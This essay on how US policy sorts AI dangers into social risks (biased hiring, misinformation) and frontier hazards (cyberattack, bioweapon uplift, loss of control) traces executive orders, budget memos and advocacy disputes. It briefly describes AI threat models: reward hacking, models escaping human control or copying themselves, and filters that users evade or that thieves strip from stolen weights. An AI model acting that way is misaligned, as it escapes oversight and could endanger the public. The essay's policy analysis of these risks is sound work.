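# Social risk or frontier hazard: how US policy debates classify the dangers of AI

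## What counts as an AI risk in Washington, and why the label matters

American lawmakers, officials and companies tend to sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups. The first, social risks, consists of discrimination, misinformation and offensive or slanted output, and US debates often call these risks political. The second, frontier hazards, consists of large-scale dangers from building and operating frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These hazards include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, loss of human control over a model, and theft of the model itself. Legislators often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

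The label matters because it tends to determine how a harm is handled. Social risks usually go to civil rights lawyers or become disputes about free speech, while frontier hazards usually go to engineers and national security officials, who ask for tests, security measures and reports. People who disagree about AI policy in Washington often disagree first about which category a harm belongs in, or whether two is the right number of categories.

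### A hiring tool and a hacking tool

The standard example of a social risk is Amazon's hiring tool. Starting in 2014, a team there built programs to review job applicants' résumés and give each candidate one to five stars. The company's own specialists found that the tool marked women down, as Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The model had learned to give less weight to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). This is algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of a protected group that results from an automated system, even if nobody intends it. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, intended or not.

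The example is dated. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, and asked for a yes or no on each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve newer models in the gender test, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The 2023 model also favoured White-sounding names, while the later ones showed either no gap or the reverse. The study tested one-word answers from bare models rather than commercial screening products, so it does not show that any particular employer's screening is fair. Results also depend on what the models are asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

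As Gao and colleagues point out, a tool that favours women also discriminates, so bias in either direction falls in the same legal category. Courts are still working out who is legally responsible for it. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers, must face claims of bias against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday calls the claims false and told Insurance Journal that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

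One example of a frontier hazard is a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. Most programs contain mistakes. For instance, a program may accept more input than it has room to store, so that the excess overwrites other parts of the computer's memory. An attacker who finds such a mistake can write an exploit, a piece of input or code that uses the mistake to take control of the machine. A model that does this work automatically can repeat it against thousands of targets for whoever is giving it instructions. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, put this ability on a short list of those that make a model dangerous: "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets".

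The harms also differ in how they can be detected. An applicant whom the hiring tool rejects will probably never learn why, and the pattern appears only in statistics over many applicants. A break-in is a single event that a tester can stage in a laboratory before the model goes on sale.

### How a label picks a culprit and a remedy

Communication scholars call this kind of sorting framing, which means presenting a problem so that one cause, one responsible party and one remedy stand out. The usual definition comes from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which says that a speaker frames an issue by selecting certain parts of it and making them more noticeable than the rest. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience*, written for students, lists four things a frame does in Entman's sense: it defines a problem, diagnoses the causes, makes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. Two people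 can describe the same event accurately and still frame it differently by leaving out different parts.

The four functions apply to the hiring tool roughly as follows. The problem is unequal treatment, and the cause is a history of unequal hiring plus an employer who trusted software that had learned from it. The judgment is that this is unjust, and the remedy is an audit or a lawsuit. For the hacking tool, the problem is an attack that could spread, and the cause is an ability that a developer built and failed to contain. The judgment is that the developer was reckless, and the remedy is testing before release and better security around the model.

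Biden's order used both frames, and gave each kind of harm its own officials and its own sort of duty:

| | Social risk | Frontier hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Hiring tool that rejects more women | Model that finds and exploits software flaws |
| Responsible party | The employer, lender or landlord using the system, sometimes its vendor | The company that trained the model |
| Kind of evidence | Comparison of outcomes between groups | Tests of what the model can do |
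| Agency | Justice, Labor, Housing and Urban Development | Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security |
| Type of rule | Anti-discrimination law, with guidance on applying it to AI | Reports to the government above a computation threshold |

Other institutions have since developed to address frontier hazards. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. States also write AI rules for both kinds of risk, which raises the question of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

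Some cases fit either frame. Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for making a toxin. On one reading, the problem is the chatbot's answer. Axios, in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, classes accurate bioweapon instructions as "harmful information", along with wrong labels for toxic mushrooms. On this reading, the cause is a gap in the company's content moderation, meaning the rules and filters that decide what a platform carries or what a model will say. A better filter solves the problem once it makes the chatbot refuse, but it also raises a speech question. Any filter will refuse some people with good reasons to ask, such as a toxicology student, so somebody has to decide what it should block.

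On the other reading, the danger lies in what the model can help people do, measured by how much further a non-expert gets with the chatbot than with a library and a search engine. Biden's order took this view. It covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards against such use. One practical reason to include those models is that users find ways around filters, and a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, may be able to remove the filters. The remedies therefore come earlier, in testing the model before release and guarding its weights.

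The two readings differ even when the chatbot gets the recipe wrong. A content moderator would treat a recipe that produces nothing as misinformation, while a weapons specialist would be mildly reassured.

Whether people first encounter AI as a social risk or a frontier hazard depends partly on where they look. In state capitals, they find mostly the social frame. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 61% of reports by state AI committees highlighted discrimination and toxicity, and 44% highlighted misinformation. In the news, the frame varies by outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared US outlets across five political ratings and found significant differences in coverage of discrimination and toxicity, and of malicious misuse. The misuse finding casts some doubt on the common idea that only social risks are political, although differences in coverage do not by themselves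 show disagreement over policy.

### Two research communities

The groups of risk also have separate histories, and largely different people work on them. Fairness researchers study whether automated systems treat groups of people equally and who is accountable when they do not. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this work to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Fairness researchers tend to look for the cause of a bad outcome in society. On this view, the Amazon tool did its job, and the bad outcome came from the pattern it found and reproduced.

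Research on extinction risk started from an argument by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned the worry into five engineering problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects of pursuing a goal;
- preventing "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted;
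- supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable in conditions unlike its training.

All five concern a system that goes wrong by itself, not one that terrorists or hackers misuse. The present category of frontier hazards is broader than the one these researchers began with, because it includes weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. Much of their support came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and treats preventing extinction as a moral priority.

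Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, first by keyword and then with a language model. About 45% used only safety keywords, about 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% a mixture. In the co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The separation is real, but keywords are a crude way to sort people, and many researchers are less tied to one camp than these figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both kinds of keywords in their work.

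OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought these communities into the same debate and added a third worry, that a chatbot trained on most of the internet could repeat its lies and slurs. Companies responded, as Axios recounts, with filters and "guardrails" that only partly worked. Some went too far, and critics on the right began to speak of "woke AI", their term for models that they say favour progressive views over accuracy. As a result, content moderation came to be grouped with biased hiring, although an offensive paragraph and a rejected job application have little in common as harms.

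In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Researchers who worked on social harms criticized it for focusing on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the quarrel partly to a factual disagreement about whether anyone will, in the foreseeable future, build autonomous systems that people cannot control. One side thinks this is likely if development continues, while the other thinks the chance is negligible or zero. The two sides also differ in their values. Researchers concerned with extinction mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while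 fairness researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Bristow and colleagues regard the two-camp picture as a caricature. The camps overlap, argue among themselves, and support many of the same policies, and plenty of people belong to neither. That seems right about researchers. In Washington, though, the caricature had some effect, because the people who worried about extinction arrived as a new and recognisable group. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), the policy analyst Will Rinehart described about a dozen meetings with them. Nearly all gave existential risk as their main motive, and only one knew of the First Amendment problems that Rinehart sees in AI regulation. Rinehart contrasts a Washington culture of statutes and litigation with a San Francisco culture of risk and alignment (making a system's goals match human intentions). The evidence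 is weak, since it comes from about a dozen conversations reported by someone sceptical of the whole concern, but the contrast helps explain why officials heard about the two groups of risk from different visitors.

### Both groups in one administration

The Biden administration began with social risks. In October 2022, after a year of hearings and consultation, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (OSTP, 2022). It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Its foreword criticized hiring and credit algorithms that reproduce existing inequities. The announcement, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), described the people the protections were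 for, including fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition and Black patients who missed a kidney transplant after an AI system underrated their disease. It did not mention weapons, cyberattack or loss of control, and it left policymakers to turn the protections into law.

The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination, in an archived copy of OSTP's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* (2025), covers "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. The word "impacts" means the definition also covers disparate impact, where nobody intended harm.

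A year later, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed executive order 14110, which covered both groups of risks. One sentence in its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The order also defines red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave, as a way to find "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as openings for misuse.

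Biden used stronger legal tools for frontier hazards, however. He invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce issued official testing guidance, those results had to cover the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, and copy itself.

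Until Commerce chose a better test, the reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's capacity reached 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the main threshold.

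On discrimination, the order mostly directed officials to use existing laws. The attorney general was to coordinate civil rights enforcement. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that hire with AI, and the housing department had 180 days to publish guidance on tenant screening. Biden only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider making lenders check their models for bias. The order did not require employers to report to the federal government how their hiring tools treated women. One fairly innocent explanation for the imbalance is that Congress had outlawed discrimination in hiring and housing decades earlier but had passed nothing comparable on dangerous models.

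In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget classified risks differently for federal agencies' own use of AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined a use as "rights-impacting" if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services, such as screening job applicants. A use was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Examples included running a dam, steering a vehicle and handling hazardous chemicals or biological agents. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to both kinds of use or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

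The budget office's division between safety and rights resembles the split between frontier hazards and social risks, but sorts the dangers differently. The budget office classified uses of AI, whereas the frontier provisions of Biden's order classified models, so even simple software could fall under safety if it ran a dam. Safety also covered harassment and voting infrastructure, while rights covered limiting the reach of protected speech, where the harm was the government moderating content. Medical diagnosis appeared on both lists in identical words.

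President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. According to Brookings's *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not affect what agencies had already done under the order, and the 2024 memo remained in effect until April. The budget office then replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merges the two categories into one, "high-impact AI".

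Brookings sees continuity in this, which is fair for most of the requirements. Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects on civil rights, and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. Job screening for federal posts, hazardous biological agents and limits on protected speech all remain on the list, but election integrity has been removed. The wording on discrimination changed more. The 2024 memo listed "equity" among the things AI could put at risk and warned of outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". The 2025 memo drops "equity" from that passage and warns of outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". A tool that rejects more women without anyone intending it easily fits the 2024 wording, but an official could argue either way about whether it fits the 2025 wording.

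## The case for keeping catastrophic hazards separate

On 5 March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, held a three-hour online meeting about what "AI safety" should mean. The agenda (NAIAC, 2024) lists fifteen speakers, including Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, and Julia Angwin, a journalist known for investigating biased algorithms.

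Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported for the news site Semafor that one unnamed attendee disliked how a wide definition put "inherently political concepts like content moderation" beside non-political work such as preventing bioweapons. The attendee worried that conservatives might then start to see "AI safety" as another name for what they call woke AI.

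Two months later, NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) took the opposite position. It called AI safety "expansive", listed bias and discrimination alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes, and urged the AI Safety Institute not to concentrate on any single aspect.

The attendee was worried about tactics, and someone could share that worry while considering biased lending as serious as bioweapons. Albergotti also quoted people who wanted to keep the subjects apart for other reasons, which lead to somewhat different rules.

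### Different problems, different expertise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of the extinction argument, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks' AIs "make fair loans" are separate projects that need separate names. He thinks it is usually wiser "to think about different problems differently".

A bank can correct an unfair lending model after it fails. An auditor compares approval rates across groups and finds a gap that the applicants' finances do not explain. The bank then retrains the model or drops it, and a court may order compensation. The failure is hard on the people the bank refused, but the bank can use what it learned to improve the next model.

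Yudkowsky thinks no such correction would be possible with a machine more intelligent than people. In a 2025 interview on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, summarised in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, he described the danger as a very powerful system that is indifferent to human survival. ForkLog adds that he dismissed disputes over whether chatbots sound progressive. In his view, teaching a system to talk in a certain way is fundamentally different from having it act that way once it is "smarter than you". If engineers failed to get its goals right on the first attempt, there would be no second chance, "because everyone will die".

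If that is right, the two jobs need different people. A fairness auditor works from records of decisions a system has already made, while a researcher on loss of control has to predict the behaviour of a system nobody has built yet. Stamos sorts the field similarly in *AI Safety Part I*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, with alignment researchers looking 4 to 25 years ahead and fairness researchers looking at current systems. The slides also list trust and safety staff, who police abuse on online platforms.

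The argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for other frontier hazards. A model that helps a beginner break into a hospital's computers could do great damage, but engineers would survive to study the incident, much as the bank studies its audit. The skills are also less separate than they appear in the slides, since many researchers in Roytburg and Miller's sample had worked on both sides.

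Yudkowsky's reasoning supports separate research budgets, separate tests, and rules that stop a dangerous system before anyone builds it. His own proposals go far in that direction. Albergotti mentions an article in *Time* about the possible need for airstrikes on data centres. Expertise in lending law is of little use in judging that idea.

### Precise names and separate statutes

Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. He advised people who worry about AI to name their particular worry: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes". He gave the same advice about the risks of models that anyone can download.

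The practical reason to separate these hazards in a bill is that different people are at fault for them. Whoever made or spread a deepfake, a fabricated image or recording of a real person, is usually at fault for it, while the developer is at fault for releasing a dangerous model. A legislator who covers both with one duty of "safety" will probably word it so generally that neither can tell what it requires. Aguirre's advice would also split up the frontier hazards, because a rule about guarding model weights does little about an AI company that sells help with hacking.

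California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, keeps catastrophic hazards separate. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said in the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that the bill focused on deaths, massive cyberattacks and bioweapons and was "never intended to cover the field". He pointed to other bills on discrimination, deepfakes and scams. He told Lawfare that constituents were nervous about both algorithmic discrimination and catastrophe.

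Defining each harm precisely means that each needs its own bill, sponsor and majority, so a harm that attracts no sponsor gets no law. The approach therefore suits a legislature like California's, which passes many AI bills, better than it suits Congress.

Supporters of a narrow meaning sometimes add that the term was originally theirs. Axios traces the phrase "AI safety" to researchers who worried about existential risk around 2014, though Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies that safety work always covered a broad range of harms. Fearnley and Habli only partly support the narrow side. They argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, in which a word for harm gradually stretches to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. But their baseline is safety science, the older discipline that studies how to prevent accidents, and by that standard existential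 risk and systemic injustice are both recent additions. The word's history therefore does little to settle the dispute, and Aguirre's argument is stronger without it.

### What one agency can do

Albergotti's own argument is that no single agency or profession has the capacity to handle every risk from AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects American workers from physical harm on the job. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent workplace discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product a business makes and cut the business's carbon emissions. OSHA would not have the capacity for all of that. In Albergotti's view, the people who keep criminals from making bioweapons "probably shouldn't be the same ones" who see to the ethnic diversity of generated images.

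Albergotti thought this kind of merging had already begun. The AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team.

This argument for a division of labour does not depend on Yudkowsky's beliefs about superintelligence. Albergotti regards today's AI as automation that has large effects on society but no mind of its own. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still want one office to handle weapons testing and another to handle hiring bias.

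Keeping catastrophic hazards separate depends on another office handling the social risks. OSHA can leave discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. Biden's 2023 order divided the work on AI among agencies in much the same way. If officials narrow the safety office and no other agency takes on the social risks, they have dropped those risks.

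Assigning risks to separate offices also doesn't require separate terms for them. The Labor Department contains both OSHA and job-training programmes, and its staff don't confuse the two. Albergotti's comparison supports specialised teams and a narrow technical testing body of the kind CAISI has become, but a government could have those under a broad definition of safety.

### The price of an association with diversity disputes

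Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, made the political argument more harshly than the attendee had. He told Albergotti that the "purposeful confusion of terms" was absurd, and that protecting civilisation was a separate issue from how many Muslim women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. He argued that the confusion helps people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes), who know how to work a bureaucracy.

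Solana suspected that bias campaigners wanted to make their own cause seem as urgent as preventing extinction. Yudkowsky suspected a different motive. He said most people who work on AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk" and were perhaps widening the definition to stop efforts against extinction. Neither man offered evidence, and Yudkowsky called his version a guess.

The argument does not depend on a conspiracy. A Republican senator who is willing to fund tests of whether AI helps people make bioweapons, but who objects to diversity rules, may well vote against a bill that gives one agency both jobs. The meeting was also badly timed, coming shortly after Google's Gemini had produced images of America's founders as Black. By June, Axios was comparing "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone supports but each side defines in its own way. The attendee had foreseen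 the trouble, although it is hard to say how much of it the broad definition caused. Elon Musk and others were already attacking chatbot guardrails, and would have done so whatever term was used.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, also argues for a single-minded movement, but it rejects the assumption, common among people who make this case, that frontier hazards are non-political. The essay argues that anyone who asks governments to regulate computing power, make rich companies liable and sign treaties with rivals is already in politics. It compares a safety advocate who comments on everything to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Even if the astronomer is right about zoning, listeners will begin to doubt the warning about the asteroid.

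The essay's main evidence is climate change, which split the parties even though its message was about as universal as a cause's message can be. The essay blames industries that stood to lose money and worked to make the issue look left-wing, and activists who helped them by taking up one unrelated cause after another. If that history is a guide, dropping bias from the agenda would remove one excuse for opposing frontier rules but leave the financial reasons in place. The essay therefore recommends that organisations be formally nonpartisan and deliberately recruit champions in both parties, in addition to staying silent on other causes. Some readers disagreed in the comments, including one who argued that an aversion to the left had led safety-minded people to join the AI companies and race with them.

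The political argument is for narrow bills that cover issues conservatives already care about, such as weapons and the theft of models, and leave out bias and speech.

### Real but separate, or trivial

People can back the same narrow bill while disagreeing about what it leaves out. Yudkowsky described fair lending as a project in its own right, and Wiener expected other bills to deal with discrimination. Both saw the social risks as real but thought they should be addressed elsewhere. Albergotti's position is close to theirs, since the OSHA comparison implies that someone should work on discrimination and retraining.

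Solana, by contrast, uses the example of a picture of a mechanic that lacks a headscarf. Hardly anyone is worse off because of that, whereas a family may lose a house if a bank wrongly refuses it a mortgage. Solana's remark doesn't mention lending or hiring, so it doesn't show what he thinks of them. But a listener who takes the headscarf as typical of the whole category will conclude that the category can be dropped.

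In a hearing on frontier models, people who think AI discrimination is a real but separate harm are hard to tell apart from people who think it is trivial, because both groups vote the same way. The difference appears when a discrimination bill comes up, because only the first group has a reason to support a well-drafted one, or at least to say which existing law already covers the harm.

### Has separation worked?

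By early 2025 governments had begun to narrow the term "AI safety", though hardly in the way its defenders had hoped. The United States and Britain were recasting it as mainly a matter of security, and experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) warned that a narrow approach might leave out bias. The change did not obviously help work on catastrophic risks. In February 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht complained in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that governments had dropped the word "safety" from the safety summits and condemned the idea of safety policy. Leicht thought it natural to blame a damaged brand, but also called for a change of strategy.

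In September 2025, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* gave a new argument for separation. Leicht argued that a popular movement needs fixed demands and visible results to hold together, and that AI safety has neither. Its useful demands change with the technology. A movement built around a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would by then have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their followers. Leicht therefore expected supporters who had joined over bias, discrimination or the environment to take over the movement. He preferred narrow groups such as Encode, a youth advocacy organisation that had made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

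That was a forecast, and others drew the opposite lesson from the same record. In April 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that relying on a few well-connected experts had already failed, and that worries about jobs, children and surveillance could help get extinction risk onto the agenda. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise found that messages centred on existential risk had not mobilised the public for long. When the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages that combined current problems with future risks, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation. This was a single message test, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that mixing the two always drives conservatives away.

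Yudkowsky has since sought a larger audience while keeping the distinction. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the extinction argument to the general public. Transformer reports that in February 2026 the two met Senator Bernie Sanders, whose politics centre on the power of billionaires.

Aguirre has moved further, and is now a long way from his earlier view that each concern should be discussed by itself. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of 33 principles with support from trade unions, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, quotes a single statement in which Aguirre raises harm to children, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Listing 33 separate principles is arguably still a way of being precise about each concern.

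Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public wants it. It also calls for rules on addictive chatbots, children's wellbeing, privacy and monopolies. None of its principles mentions bias, discrimination or misinformation, which shows the limits of the coalition's agreement. Conservative critics of AI select similar concerns. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, told Transformer in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the sceptics have "two big buckets" of concern, acute harms and existential threats. Her examples of acute harm were children's online safety and chatbots that exploit users or worsen a mental health crisis.

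## The case for one broad definition of safety

Vice President Kamala Harris argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023. She was due the next day at a British-hosted summit on AI safety, where existential risk was the main subject. In the speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and needed a global response. She also described harms to individuals: an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. "Is that not existential for her?" she asked about the woman, and she asked much the same about the others.

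This argument uses "existential" both for the survival of the species, as it was used at the summit, and for the ruin of one life, as Harris used it. Anyone who ranks dangers by the number of people they could kill will see no reason to group the two. Her examples better support a claim about what governments owe people. The man without a health plan has lost something the law is supposed to protect, and officials owe him no less because a future model might threaten everybody.

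Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech. She also called the AI companies' voluntary commitments only an initial step and asked Congress to pass legislation.

### Who had the word first

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint, made a historical argument for the same definition. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on that research, and that the work "always included a broad definition of safety". By her account, the narrower definition came later, when Britain's AI Safety Institute tried in late 2023 to limit the term to technical problems with future advanced systems.

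Albergotti, like Axios, traces the phrase "AI safety" to people worried about catastrophe, and adds that those who studied algorithmic bias saw themselves as working in a separate field. In US government policy, however, the broad meaning came first. The Blueprint, published a year before the British institute existed, opened with the principle of "safe and effective systems". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads that principle as covering discrimination and bias. Albergotti's account is probably more accurate for researchers who called their own field AI safety.

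Nelson also answered the worry about losing conservatives. She said the broad definition covers young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, all of which have some bipartisan support. Harris had used none of these examples in London, but they were well chosen. The coalition that the Future of Life Institute assembled in 2026 also cares about children and chatbots, although it left out bias.

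A narrow bill does not necessarily face less opposition, either. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic harm, applied to a very narrow class of advanced models, yet large parts of the technology industry fought it "with all their might", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. That is evidence about companies, though, and advocates of a narrow definition were mostly thinking of Republican legislators.

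### Safety for whom?

Nelson had made a deeper argument in July 2023 in "AI safety on whose terms?", a *Science* article written with the philosopher Seth Lazar. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, summarises their argument in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), saying that the usual technical agenda cannot settle what accountability AI companies owe, or how to govern a technology that may transform society. Lazar and Nelson warned that people use unchecked digital technologies to "pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights", and concluded that making AI safe includes protecting those rights.

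Their alternative is a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the people around it as one system. Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to a coal mine study by Britain's Tavistock Institute soon after the Second World War. The researchers wanted to know why new machinery had not raised output per worker as expected. The miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug. The machines needed many workers at once, which broke up the teams and hid each person's contribution. The miners slowed down, and inspecting the machines could not have revealed why.

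NAIAC applied the same reasoning to AI in 2024. A self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians is both biased and dangerous. A language model that writes a convincing phishing email has made no technical error, and the harm depends on who asked for the email and who receives it. NAIAC cited a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations measured what a system could do rather than how people used it or how it affected society.

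Even a complete set of tests would leave some questions open. If a state uses a model to flag suspicious claims for disability benefits, engineers can set it to flag more or fewer claims. Flagging more catches more fraud but also cuts off more honest claimants. Better engineering may reduce both kinds of mistake, but as long as some remain, somebody has to decide whether a stolen payment is worse than a disabled person going without one, which can't be determined by measuring the model.

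In December 2023, Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director and a member of NAIAC, cited Lazar and Nelson and asked senators "whose risks are foregrounded, whose safety is protected", and whose values AI systems should follow (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). She was criticising alignment research in particular, because engineers can align a system perfectly with what its owner wants, and that owner may be a malign government or a company that puts profit first.

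Wang accepts that asking whose safety officials have in mind may seem irrelevant to people who worry about extinction, since everyone would die. But steps against extinction also involve political choices. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly in the name of safety, and Wang points out that the resulting tension may increase existential risk as much as reduce it. Officials who speak only of "humanity" can easily overlook that trade-off. Wang's argument seems right about the choice of remedy, but somebody still has to find out whether people can control the model.

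In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford for safety researchers and fairness researchers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports his view that setting a goal such as "safety" requires deep technical work combined with equally serious work on society (Stanford HAI, 2024).

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini offer a simpler definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as work on terrorism and runaway agents. They think the boundary matters because it affects who reads whom, where funding goes, and which researchers officials treat as experts.

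The broad definition of safety conflicts less with Yudkowsky's priorities than it may seem to. It leaves people to judge each project on its merits, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could accept it and still spend nearly all the money on preventing extinction.

### Documented harm before speculative harm

Haven addressed a session on "doomsday scenarios" at the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of private meetings with outside experts that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened. She asked Congress to begin with harms already backed by evidence, including racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, civil rights abuses in policing and damage to workers' prospects. She called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" by definition, and contrasted them with the threat of nuclear weapons, which politicians acted on with clear evidence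 of what the bombs did to people.

One of her examples is now outdated. She listed a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure among the scenarios without empirical support, alongside an uncontrollable superintelligence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find such weaknesses very quickly, and held it back from general release. In a radio interview, KALW's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), Nelson said that releasing the model to the world would have been "incredibly dangerous". If Congress had waited for documented harm from a model like that, it would have acted only after an attack.

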